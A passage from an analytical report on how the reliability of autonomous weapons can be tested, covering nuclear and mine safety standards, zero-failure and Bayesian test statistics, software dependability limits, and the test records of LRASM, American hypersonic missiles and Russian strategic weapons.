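| Anti-personnel mine after 30 days | It has not destroyed itself | 1 in 10 |
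| Anti-personnel mine after 120 days | It can still work as a mine | 1 in 1,000 |

The nuclear figures address only one of two requirements. The Department of Defense requires a nuclear weapon to explode on its target whenever the President orders its use, and at no other time, which specialists call the always/never problem. According to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, every feature that prevents an accidental explosion is also one more part that could fail and turn the weapon into a dud. When engineers at Sandia proposed an extra safety switch for missile warheads in the late 1950s, the US Army objected that it would hurt reliability. The seeker's threshold involves the same kind of trade-off, in which protecting against one failure makes the other more likely.

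Weaver, a Sandia engineer, traces the limits to criteria set in 1968 by Carl Walske, a Pentagon official. Until then, it was often unclear whether a stated probability referred to one weapon or the whole stockpile, or to a year or a weapon's lifetime. Some agencies assumed that an accident had already happened, while others included the chance of the accident. Walske's criteria specified what each probability referred to. Any standard for autonomous weapons would need the same precision, because "a 1% error rate" could refer to each ship in view, each missile launched or each salvo. In the examples above, a 1% error rate led to an 18% chance of at least one error across 20 ships and an 11.4% chance across twelve missiles.

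Engineers justify a rate of one in a billion by surrounding the parts that cause a detonation with several separate protections, rather than by testing a billion weapons. If three protections each fail once in a thousand times, and fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion. Weaver warns that independence becomes harder to achieve as a design grows more complex. An accident in 1961 showed how one event can defeat several protections. A B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. The break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, and a single low-voltage switch prevented the detonation.

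Many weapons still fell short of the limit after it was written down. *How safe is safe*, an expert panel's report under the title *Nuclear weapon safety*, found that most weapons then in the stockpile would need to be changed or retired. According to Weaver, only half the weapons in the stockpile in 1990 had the safety design that Sandia's engineers had recommended more than two decades earlier. The Department of Defense now states that all American warheads meet the criteria.

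The nuclear method transfers poorly to target choice. A nuclear weapon should do nothing until it receives its signals, and engineers can make the enabling signal unlike anything that a fire or a lightning strike would produce. A missile searching for a ship already has permission to attack, and it is triggered by the appearance of its target, which a freighter may share and an enemy may imitate. Two different sensors could provide a partly independent check, since a freighter that resembles a warship in infrared probably does not emit the same radar signals. But a missile that requires both sensors to agree will more often fail to recognise a warship whose radar is off.

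The limits on mines come from Amended Protocol II to the CCW, which has been in force since December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996). The treaty text, in GICHD's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a booklet from a demining centre in Geneva, applies these limits to anti-personnel mines that an armed force scatters from a distance, and to those laid by hand unless a fence and military guards keep civilians out. According to a Polish explanatory memorandum published by INFORLEX, at least 90% of the mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. If 100 of 1,000 mines remain after that, a backup must disable at least 99 of them by day 120. For other mines scattered from a distance, such as those meant for vehicles, the treaty requires self-destruction or a similar mechanism only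 "to the extent feasible".

These rates limit how long a mine stays dangerous but not whom it strikes in that time, so a mine that maims a farmer on its tenth day still meets the technical standard. The same approach can help with loitering munitions, because limiting their search time reduces wrong engagements even if target recognition never improves. But neither the nuclear criteria nor the mine rates specify how often a working weapon may choose the wrong target.

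### Reliable for which task, and in whose hands

Critics often argue that autonomous weapons are too unreliable to use lawfully. The law of war forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, and a weapon that strikes unpredictably seems to fall under that ban wherever it is used. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, the philosopher Nathan Wood replies that a weapon can be called reliable or unreliable only for a particular task, place and user. He therefore thinks unreliability cannot be a basis for judging autonomous weapons as a whole.

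Wood begins with a rifle and considers only how often it jams. Even a rifle has no single jamming rate, because it jams more in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and a sandstorm can change the rate within an hour. The rate also depends on the user, since a trained marine keeps sand out of the mechanism. Wood also argues that people cannot call a weapon reliable if they cannot predict what it will do, and that an engineer can predict a complicated machine better than a layperson can.

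Wood's most telling example is the anti-radar missile, which generally homes on the strongest radio source in its field of view and cannot tell a civilian transmitter from a military one. If a crew fires it where both are operating, it may well destroy the civilian one. Wood calls this predictable misbehaviour and blames the crew for using the missile in the wrong place. He thinks militaries should ask whether a weapon is reliable when particular people use it for a particular task, and should compare people using autonomous weapons with people using ordinary ones.

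He is right about context, since the seeker in the earlier example has an 18% chance of a false match among 20 merchant ships and no chance of one in an empty sea. The *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) makes the compatible claim that autonomous weapons can be highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviour. It cites close-in defensive guns of the Phalanx type as an example but gives no figures.

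General conclusions about reliability are still possible even though it depends on context. A critic can accept everything Wood says about rifles and still argue that no crew could use a particular weapon reliably in a city. If the same were true everywhere an army would realistically use it, the critic could conclude that the weapon is unreliable in general. Wood refutes the claim that autonomous weapons are unreliable *as such*, but determining whether any of them is reliable enough anywhere still requires evidence.

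Wood's argument is weaker when he moves from predictability to reliability. A missile's chance of hitting a freighter does not depend on how much the person forecasting it knows. Crews change that chance by maintaining the missile, choosing when to fire and sometimes deciding not to. They do not need to understand the missile's inner workings, as Wood accepts in a note that compares opaque AI to combat dogs. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) sets out a theory of knowledge that supports him here, reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot explain why the process works. People trust thermometers on that basis, and a commander might also trust an opaque recogniser with a good record.

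It is hard to decide what counts as the same process, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem. A record of finding ships in clear weather is weak evidence of how the same software will perform at night in a crowded strait under jamming. The problem leads back to Wood's point about context.

A missile built for penetration is the hardest case for his view, because he relies on competent users to know a weapon's limits and keep it away from places where it would go wrong. A crew can do that with an anti-radar missile whose rule fits in one sentence, but a learned profile gives them no such rule. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune in which image-recognition networks classified patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals or other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. Those were early networks, and the researchers had chosen the images to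 fool them, but few users would have predicted the mistakes.

The crew also knows little about the area where the missile will choose its target. Nobody may have observed it for some time, and the enemy may have concealed the defences on the way. Wood says that an autonomous weapon stays reliable partly through its crew's ability to respond quickly to jamming, but a crew cannot do this for a missile that is out of contact. By his test, they might be unable to say whether the missile is reliable for the task. His way of assigning blame would then make them responsible for firing it without knowing.

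In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) question whether makers train targeting software on enough data. They cite the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose target-recognition software learned from more than 800,000 frames, equivalent to a little over nine hours of film at cinema speed. The comparison with film is imperfect, because still images chosen for their variety can cover far more than continuous film of the same length. A better measure would be how well the images cover the conditions in which the missile will be used, including the ways an enemy might disguise a tank.

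*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* uses the just war tradition to argue for a duty to test such weapons rigorously for safety and reliability before deploying them. For the missiles in the salvo example, that would mean measuring the 1% rate of wrong engagements under realistic conditions, and rarer failures take more tests to measure.

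## How many tests it takes to show that a failure is rare

A missile that fails one time in ten has about a 12% chance of completing 20 test shots without a failure. A short run of successful tests is therefore weak evidence that failures are rare, and the rarer the failure, the more tests are needed.

### The zero-failure formula

Suppose a missile has reliability R and each test is independent of the others. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is Rⁿ. Testers who want to claim a reliability of at least R need n to be large enough that a worse missile would probably have failed by then. If they want confidence C, the chance of a lucky clean run can be no more than 1 − C:

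Rⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

For 99% reliability at 95% confidence, that is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1, so the testers need 299 shots.

| Reliability claimed | Failure-free tests for 90% confidence | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 22 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 45 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 230 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 2,302 | 2,995 |

Here, 95% confidence means that a missile less than 99% reliable would have less than a 5% chance of completing 299 test shots without a failure. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the missile is at least 99% reliable.

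The right-hand column follows a shortcut called the rule of three. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for a small failure rate p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so n is roughly 3/p. After n tests without a failure, testers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This limit is about 1% after 300 tests and about 10% after 30.

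If one shot fails, the testers need 473 shots in total to support the same claim of 99% reliability, and if two fail, they need 628. If they stop at 299 with one failure, they can claim only about 98.4% reliability, or keep the 99% claim and lower their confidence to 80%. They also have to choose the number of shots and the number of failures allowed before testing starts. If they plan 299 shots and extend the trial to 473 only when one fails, a missile that is exactly 99% reliable gets two chances to pass, and will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

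Good missiles can fail such tests too. A missile that is 99.9% reliable, with a tenth of the permitted failure rate, still has about a one in four chance of at least one failure in 299 shots.

### What 299 shots would cost

LRASM, an American anti-ship missile, has a published unit cost of $3.24 million. At that price, the 299 live shots needed for 99% would cost about $969 million, and the 2,995 needed for 99.9% would cost $9.7 billion. Those sums cover only the missiles. To find out how often the missile attacks the wrong ship, testers would also have to put other ships in its way and risk losing them.

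Nobody runs enough flight tests of a missile to show that failures are rare. Published accounts describe about six air-launched flight tests of the LRASM anti-ship missile before it entered service in 2018, some with more than one missile. Ten successes in a row would show, at 95% confidence, only that the missile is at least 74% reliable. It may be far more reliable than that, but the flight tests alone could not show it.

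Most of the evidence has to come from cheaper tests. Engineers can attach a seeker to an aircraft and fly it past ships repeatedly, as they began doing with LRASM's sensors in May 2012, more than a year before the missile's first flight. Each pass tests recognition without using up a missile, although it can't test the launch, the engine or the final dive. The passes are also not fully independent, and a hundred runs past the same ship on the same afternoon are closer to one test than to a hundred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, similarly warn that a driverless car's successive decisions are "at best" approximately independent.

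On a laboratory rig, the real seeker and guidance computer respond to artificial scenes or signals while another computer calculates where the missile would have flown. This can expose faults in timing and in the connections between parts, and engineers can repeat a dangerous situation as often as they like. However, the seeker is tested only on imitations of ships. Pure simulation uses no missile hardware, which makes millions of runs practical.

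*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) accepts that fast computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but points out that the doubt is then about the test equipment and the "oracle", the rule or program that decides whether each result was right. Suppose engineers see a 5% chance that their simulator draws ships in a way that hides a flaw in the seeker. They cannot be much more than 95% sure that the missile is reliable, however many simulated runs it completes without failing.

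Live shots are still a useful check on the simulator, even though ten of them are far too few to confirm a prediction of 99% reliability. If the simulator predicts 99% and two of the first ten missiles fail, the prediction is probably wrong, because missiles that reliable would fail two or more times in only about one in 230 such trials.

### Software that must almost never fail

The classic results on testing concern software with much stricter requirements. In 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistics could not establish the reliability expected of aircraft controls. They assumed a required failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for missions of one to ten hours. Software doesn't wear out, so its faults are there from the beginning, but failures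 look random because the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably. Testers who can see only inputs and outputs must therefore run the program and wait for failures.

A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once every ten billion hours. Testing one copy continuously would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

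Butler and Finelli then considered whether testers could save time by fixing each fault and projecting the improvement forward. They fitted such a trend to six experimental programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program, because the remaining faults appear less and less often.

Another possible way to avoid the long test is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood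 and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one version is more likely to defeat another. Recognisers trained on similar pictures could easily share mistakes in this way. Measuring how often versions fail together requires the same impossibly long test as before.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different calculation. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and sees it run for t hours without failure should give it a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failure. Without other strong evidence, the observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving the program a 50% chance of completing a billion more.

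Regulators have responded by relying partly on how people build the software. Littlewood and Strigini quote a civil aviation standard that sets no numerical limit on software errors because no method could verify one. They object that its guidelines on good practice give far less assurance than the requirement implies. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics, still highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

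These results apply only partly to missiles. A claim of 99% reliability allows a failure rate ten million times higher than one in a billion, and the obstacle to testing it is money rather than time. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for systems that act rarely and that testers can run quickly. In their example, a system that receives one input a day needs about 1.3 years of testing if each test takes a tenth of a second. A missile that chooses a target once per flight is somewhat similar, provided someone can also check each simulated choice quickly and correctly. But if a government wants no more than one wrong engagement in 10,000 launches, showing this with live shots would take 29,956 of them without a wrong engagement, at a cost of about $97 billion.

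### Miles on the road

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars, using human drivers as the standard. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they were no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

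That assumes the cars kill no one. If they kill people at about the rate human drivers do, measuring the rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, because the precision of an estimate depends on the number of failures observed. The cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. The calculation assumes that every mile is equivalent and that the car doesn't change. Kalra and Paddock also found that better cars are harder to assess, because they provide fewer failures to count.

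Cars add to their record as they are used. Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously by 2020, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Even with no deaths, that distance would rule out only a death rate above about 15 per 100 million miles. Missiles for attacking defended ships gain hardly any such experience in peacetime, and a war may use up much of the stock before anyone has analysed the results.

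### Starting from what engineers already know

The formula leaves out everything that engineers knew before the test. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) make this objection to the road-mileage results in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. They propose a Bayesian method, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. An optimistic starting belief can produce an optimistic answer, so their version, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the software meets its design target. It then uses whichever complete set of beliefs compatible with that partial belief is least favourable to the software.

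For a record without failures, the worst case that Salako and Muhammad derive comes to

confidence = a(1 − e)ⁿ / [a(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ].

Here *a* is the assessor's starting confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a design target *e*, and *b* is the less ambitious rate that the test has to support. For a missile, suppose the target is one wrong engagement per 1,000 launches and the claim is one per 100. An assessor who starts 90% confident in the target needs 83 launches without a wrong engagement to reach 95% confidence in the claim. At LRASM's price, those launches would cost $269 million, compared with $969 million under the ordinary formula. An assessor who starts 80% confident needs 173 launches, and one who starts 50% confident needs 326, which is more than the ordinary formula requires.

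Most of the reduction in tests therefore comes from the starting belief, which someone has to justify. Littlewood and Strigini offer a way to estimate it from a developer's past successes. If all *n* of the developer's earlier products met their targets, and the assessor has no other evidence, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%. But each of those eight recognisers would have needed thousands of tests to show that it met a target of one failure in 1,000, and all eight would have to resemble the new one. Few developers can have such a record. Assessors can also use laboratory tests and reviews of the design, although turning these into a percentage takes judgment.

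The method can also mislead when the record of failures is too crude. Salako and Muhammad examine a safety monitor in a driverless car, which can intervene when it shouldn't or fail to intervene when it should. They suppose that the monitor fails once after a long failure-free run, and calculate how much more failure-free running would restore the assessor's 95% confidence. If the log records only "a failure", a finite amount is enough. If the log also records the kind of failure, an assessor who has made no assumption about how rare each kind can be loses all confidence, and no amount of later success restores it. This assessor could reasonably have believed that a sufficiently reliable monitor would almost never fail in that way, so the single failure is overwhelming evidence that the monitor is not reliable enough. Confidence can recover only if the assessor can justify a minimum rate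 for each kind of failure separately.

This result is a worst case that a real assessor would usually know enough to avoid, but it is still a good reason to record missed and wrong engagements separately. If a weapons programme logs both only as failures, then after its weapon sinks a test freighter, it might regain confidence more easily than the evidence justifies.

### Testing parts and proving others

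Complex systems are easier to test in pieces. Kalra and Paddock contrast a whole driverless car with an air bag, whose working conditions can be recreated in a laboratory. Suppose engineers test a missile's launch, flight and target recognition separately, 45 times each, and see no failures. If the three steps have reliabilities r₁, r₂ and r₃, the chance of that record is (r₁r₂r₃)⁴⁵, the same as the chance of 45 complete missiles all working. Either record supports a claim of 95% reliability at 90% confidence, but testing target recognition separately uses up no missiles.

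The calculation assumes that the steps fail independently and that no failures arise from interactions between them. A hard launch that knocks the seeker out of alignment breaks both assumptions. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that such an analysis is manageable only if designers keep interacting parts few and their interactions simple. Extra tests of one part also have a limited effect on the reliability that can be claimed for the whole missile. After 45 tests of the launch and 2,302 of the seeker, that figure is still 95%, because the launch could account for all the remaining risk. The figure for recognition alone rises to 99.9%, which is valuable if wrong engagements are the main worry.

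For some parts, engineers can replace tests with mathematical proof. They might prove that the software never permits an attack when the missile's calculated position is outside a set area, or that it always breaks off the attack when nothing matches the target profile. A successful proof covers every possible input, including those no tester would have thought of. Johnson and Butler warn that proof, too, is practical only for systems designed with it in mind.

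Littlewood and Strigini's more basic objection is that a proof applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real one. The proof about the set area assumes that the missile's estimate of its position is correct, and jamming may make that false. Recognition is harder still to prove, because a proof would need an exact written description of a warship, and engineers train recognisers without one. Proof can therefore support limits on where and when the missile may attack, which reduce the harm a recognition error can do, but engineers must still measure the error rate by testing.

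### What an update does to the evidence

All these methods assume that the missile in service is the one that passed the tests. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even a repair weakens earlier evidence, because it can introduce a new fault, and nothing limits how much worse that fault may be than the old one. Testers can regain confidence only by running the repaired program for a long time without failures. Littlewood and Strigini also report that in some large systems, repairs eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

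With ordinary software, an engineer can compare two versions line by line and argue that a change to the navigation code does not affect the fuse. Retraining a recogniser may alter almost all of its internal values. It might then identify a new class of frigate correctly but start to confuse an old class with a ferry. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires tests to use the same software version as the claim. It considers carrying evidence over between versions of a learned component probably infeasible, because nobody can explain the models well enough.

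In the Bayesian example, an update that lowers the assessor's starting confidence from 90% to 50% raises the number of fresh shots needed from 83 to 326. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes a way to count part of a driverless car's past record when the car moves to a new operating environment, if assessors can justify some confidence that it will be no less safe there. A very long record in the old environment adds little more than a fairly long one. The method does not yet cover changes to the software.

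Recorded sensor data remains more useful after a software update than old test results do. Engineers can store a seeker's data from hundreds of passes and run the new recognition software on it overnight. This can reveal that the new version fails to recognise something the old one recognised. It is weaker evidence that the new version is reliable, particularly if developers trained it on those recordings or kept adjusting it until it passed.

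Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, propose that test evidence should expire under defined conditions and that a named owner should be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Their review of 240 testing practices was aimed at military headquarters' AI agents, which can change through use without anyone issuing an update. A missile's fixed recogniser is a simpler case, but the proposal suits it well. Retraining would end the old approval, and a new sensor might too. The rule would be hardest to follow in wartime, because if an enemy alters its ships, a commander may have to choose between a well-tested recogniser that no longer fits them and a new one with almost no record.

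## Testing against a defence that is hidden and changes

A run of 299 test shots without a failure supports a claim of 99% reliability only for conditions like those of the tests. The formula assumes that each shot is a random draw from the mix of places, weather, targets, bystanders and enemy actions that the weapon will meet in service. Nobody can draw such a sample for a missile built to get past a defence, because the defender keeps some radars secret, holds back some kinds of jamming and decoys for a war, and will change the defence after the first attack.

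### Why more shots do not close the gap

Suppose the tests cover 70% of the situations a missile will meet, and it succeeds in 99% of those. Nobody has tested it in the other 30%. Its overall reliability then lies somewhere between

0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0 ≈ 0.69

and

0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 1 ≈ 0.99.

Firing another thousand missiles in the tested conditions would measure the 99% more precisely but barely narrow the range. To narrow it, testers need shots in the untested conditions, or a good reason to think those conditions resemble the tested ones. The 70% is also a guess, because nobody can count the situations a defender has hidden.

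Even the known conditions produce too many combinations to test each one. Three kinds of weather, three densities of shipping, four kinds of jamming, three kinds of decoy and three arrangements of escort ships make 324 combinations, so 299 shots could not cover each of them once. Statisticians reduce the number of shots needed with designed experiments, in which they vary several conditions at once and estimate the effect of each from the pattern of results. The office of the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently judges whether new weapons work in combat-like conditions. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) recommends designed experiments as a way to get more from scarce tests. The method works best when each condition has a mostly separate effect. If a decoy fools the seeker only in rain, a small experiment may miss it.

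A defender can also make a missile's rare failures common. Suppose a missile succeeds 99% of the time against most defences but only 50% of the time against one unusual arrangement. If that arrangement makes up a twentieth of the tests, the missile's average success rate is about 97%. Once the defenders work out which arrangement helps them, they will use it every time, and the success rate will fall to 50% even though the missile hasn't changed. Driverless cars don't have this problem, because the weather doesn't change in response to a car's weaknesses.

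Anti-radar missiles and air defences have already adapted to each other once. Air defence crews now commonly switch off their radars to escape the missiles, and the newest American version, AARGM-ER, can switch to a small radar of its own to finish the attack, according to DOT&E's *Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile*. No test can include whatever crews will do to counter this second sensor.

A full attack on a well-defended country may have no precedent. Iran's barrage of April 2024 provides some evidence about shorter-range missiles and drones, but no country has fired intercontinental missiles at a defended enemy. The American Physical Society's panel found that the defences are unproven, and the missiles that would attack them are also unproven.

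Richard and colleagues describe an assurance case as a claim, evidence, and an argument for why evidence from tests supports a claim about the system in service. A weapons programme may have a precise claim and hundreds of good test results but still lack the argument. Their study excludes simpler machine learning, but a missile's recogniser needs the same argument, which is hard to make when the defence is hidden.

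### When a learned recogniser meets something unfamiliar

Untested conditions are more dangerous because a seeker that relies on a learned recogniser often can't detect that it is in them. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental recogniser whose first training data showed a single missile from an oblique angle. Defense One reported that when the recogniser had to find several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about 25% of the time, although its confidence ratings implied 90%.

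The ratings mislead because a typical recogniser divides 100% among a fixed list of answers, such as warship, freighter and tanker. If the object is an oil platform, the software must still divide the full 100% among those answers, and most of it could go to "warship". Training can make the ratings match how often the answers are correct, but only for images like those in the training set. Requiring a higher rating before an attack therefore protects bystanders less than it seems to, because a mistake about an unfamiliar object may be rated as highly as a correct match.

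A later measurement shows how much performance can fall in ordinary conditions. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Project Maven's software, which fell to around 30% in snow. Recognition software has improved quickly since then, so these percentages are probably out of date. The size of the drop is more informative, because snow is a common condition that developers already know about.

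*Hands on the Trigger*, an April 2026 paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly over Germany or Russia. The paper also points out that the military case for autonomy is strongest when a weapon has lost contact with its operators, which is also when no one can catch such a mistake.

An enemy can make the problem worse through deception, by hiding real targets, making other objects resemble them, interfering with the sensor, or tampering with the data used to train a recogniser. Changes that would hardly mislead a person can cause the software to misidentify an object, because it may depend on details of the training images that people ignore. An error rate measured on randomly chosen images does not apply to objects that an enemy has chosen because they cause errors. A trick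 that works on one missile may also work on every identical copy, the kind of shared failure that worries Scharre.

One remedy is extra software that detects unfamiliar inputs and makes the missile break off. It would turn some wrong engagements into missed ones, which is safer for bystanders. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* asks for roughly this when it says such weapons should fail "gracefully", because it holds that testers cannot remove every risk of failure. But testers need examples of unfamiliar inputs to find out how well the detector works. An enemy who learned of the rule could also protect a warship by making it look unfamiliar.

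### What each kind of test leaves unproven

The most direct substitute for an enemy's defence is a stand-in, a set of radars and other equipment that behaves like it. Engineers build the stand-in from intelligence, so it includes only what the attacker knows or guesses about the defence. A success therefore shows only that the missile can beat that copy. In the US fiscal year ending in September 2025, the Navy attempted three AARGM-ER shots at a stand-in air defence site in California. DOT&E counts one success. The other two missiles performed poorly, and range safety staff terminated one of them in flight. Such failures are useful because they are strong evidence of a fault, and the Navy stopped firing to fix the problems.

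Test ranges also limit what can be tested. Most cannot accommodate the AARGM-ER's long reach or provide the modern targets it must face, so for three of the first four shots the Navy and Air Force cooperated to let the missile fly from one range to a target on another. Range conditions can also bias the results. DOT&E reports that the Navy needed nine attempts between November 2023 and April 2025 to complete two tests of the StormBreaker, a glide bomb with its own seeker, from its F/A-18 fighters. Bad weather, a bomb that failed to release, missing encryption keys and incompatible radio networks spoiled the other attempts. The StormBreaker is designed for bad weather, so testing it only when the weather allows leaves out some of the conditions that matter. Safety rules over land have also kept the longest test drops shorter than the required range.

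Simulations can include radars that no test range has and attacks with hundreds of missiles. DOT&E calls simulation necessary because live testing of every combat scenario is "simply not feasible", but it insists that engineers check simulators against physical tests. In fiscal 2025 it rejected one test plan and one master plan because the programmes had too few resources for that checking. Even a thorough check covers only the conditions of the physical tests. Correctly predicting ten shots in calm weather without jamming gives little reason to trust a simulator's predictions about jamming. For a new jamming pod on Navy aircraft, DOT&E had to supplement its flight results with simulation because the ranges could not reproduce the most advanced enemy systems. Such evidence can support little more than DOT&E's conclusion that the pod was at least as effective as the old one "against the threats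 tested".

Red teams, groups of people who play the enemy, come closest to reproducing an opponent who adapts, because they can study the weapon and change their approach when something fails. In May 2025 the Navy ran a cyber test of the LRASM anti-ship missile in which testers worked with the programme to look for weaknesses, and it planned a second test in which they would act as an adversary. A red team could attack target recognition in a similar way. But red teams have limited time, and DOT&E's list of common test limitations includes networks that testers were not allowed to attack. A red team may therefore miss a weakness that a hostile state would find after a year of trying.

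Staged release puts the weapon into service gradually. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* endorses "graded autonomy", in which an armed force slowly increases the risks it permits the weapon to take unsupervised, much as hospitals do with junior doctors. The force may also certify only some of the weapon's functions at first. For example, commanders might initially allow an anti-ship missile to choose its target only in remote waters and after a recent sighting. This limits the harm while evidence accumulates, but each stage produces evidence mainly about its own conditions. No peacetime stage includes the enemy's hidden defences, so conditions change most at the last step, from peace to war.

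### The record of LRASM and the American hypersonic missiles

LRASM is the most relevant American case, because the missile has to survive a ship's defences and find the ship on its own. In fiscal 2018, DOT&E described the missile's testing as limited and partially successful, and warned that the Navy might not be able to validate the simulation needed to evaluate it. The Navy put an improved version, LRASM 1.1, into service in November 2023, before its formal operational test. In March 2024, aircraft fired a salvo of four at a moving target at sea. According to DOT&E's *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1*, that year's results showed that the missile could hit its target in "benign conditions". A shot in July 2024 was supposed to measure the damage the missile does, but faulty test instruments did not collect the data.

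The largest test so far was a salvo of seven missiles in March 2025, again at a moving target but in more realistic and demanding conditions than before. Even so, DOT&E wrote in its next report that all live shots had been in benign weather and against benign threats, and that only simulation had covered harsher conditions. The Navy was still working to validate the simulation, seven years after the first warning. The detailed results of the seven-missile salvo are reserved for a classified report. As evidence about varied conditions, the eleven missiles fired in the two salvos are closer to two tests than to eleven.

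The hypersonic missiles have a shorter record. The Army's Dark Eagle and the Navy's Conventional Prompt Strike use the same missile, a rocket that releases a glider. The missile made its first successful flight from an Army launcher in December 2024 and flew from a Navy launcher in April 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* reports another successful launch on March 26, 2026, and cites an Army official who said that month that a unit in Washington State would soon receive its first operational missiles.

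DOT&E's *Long Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* finds too little data to judge whether Dark Eagle is effective or can survive, and does not expect enough before early 2027. The Army had not yet evaluated how the system performs under physical, electronic or cyber attack. The Navy's version has the stated mission of penetrating air defences, but *Conventional Prompt Strike (CPS)* reports that the Navy has evaluated the missile in a contested environment only "to a limited extent". The early flight tests also lacked realistic targets, and a full assessment will come after fiscal 2030. Three successful flights show that the rocket and glider can work, but the public record does not show how often they would get past a defence. It also contains no test of a glider choosing its own target.

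Other missiles have similar gaps. DOT&E has asked the Army two years in a row to fire its new Precision Strike Missile while someone jams its satellite navigation, most recently in its 2025 assessment, which also calls for more resources for reliability testing. The Air Force's hypersonic ARRW failed a series of early tests, and in 2023 the service's civilian head favoured a different missile. In 2025 the Air Force decided to buy ARRW after all, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*, and the 2026 budget includes $362 million for it.

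In fiscal 2025, DOT&E judged the testing of 16 out of 26 systems adequate, across all types of equipment from trucks to software. It had enough evidence to assess the combat effectiveness of only 11 systems and found four of them (36%) effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. The fall may mean little, because if the true rate were still 53%, four or fewer successes out of 11 would happen by chance about one year in five.

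### Russian claims and outside confirmation

Russia says four of its newest nuclear weapons can defeat any missile defence. Nearly everything known about their performance comes from the Russian government. The table separates the government's main claims up to the end of 2025 from what outsiders could confirm.

| Weapon | Official claim | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Avangard, a hypersonic glider | In service since December 2019 | Russia showed it to US arms control inspectors in November 2019 |
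| Sarmat, an intercontinental ballistic missile | A successful first full flight in April 2022 | The Pentagon said it had received advance notice of the launch. Satellite photographs from September 2024 showed a large crater at the test silo |
| Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile | A flight of 14,000 km lasting about 15 hours in October 2025 | The head of Norway's military intelligence confirmed a launch from the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya |
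| Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo | A run under nuclear power in October 2025 | None accompanied the announcement |

The confirmations establish that a weapon exists or that a launch took place. Inspecting a glider on the ground reveals nothing about how it would fare against interceptors. The crater at Sarmat's silo is strong evidence of a serious accident, which Moscow had not announced. After the Burevestnik flight, Russia's chief of staff, General Gerasimov, said the missile's manoeuvres had shown it could evade air and missile defences. They showed at most that it could manoeuvre, since nobody is known to have tried to shoot it down. Russia may have better evidence in secret, but neither country's test ranges can reproduce the other's hidden defences.

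All four weapons carry nuclear warheads to targets that people can choose beforehand. Even complete test records would therefore provide evidence about flight and getting past defences, but almost none about how reliably a weapon chooses its own target.

### Fewer people to check the tests

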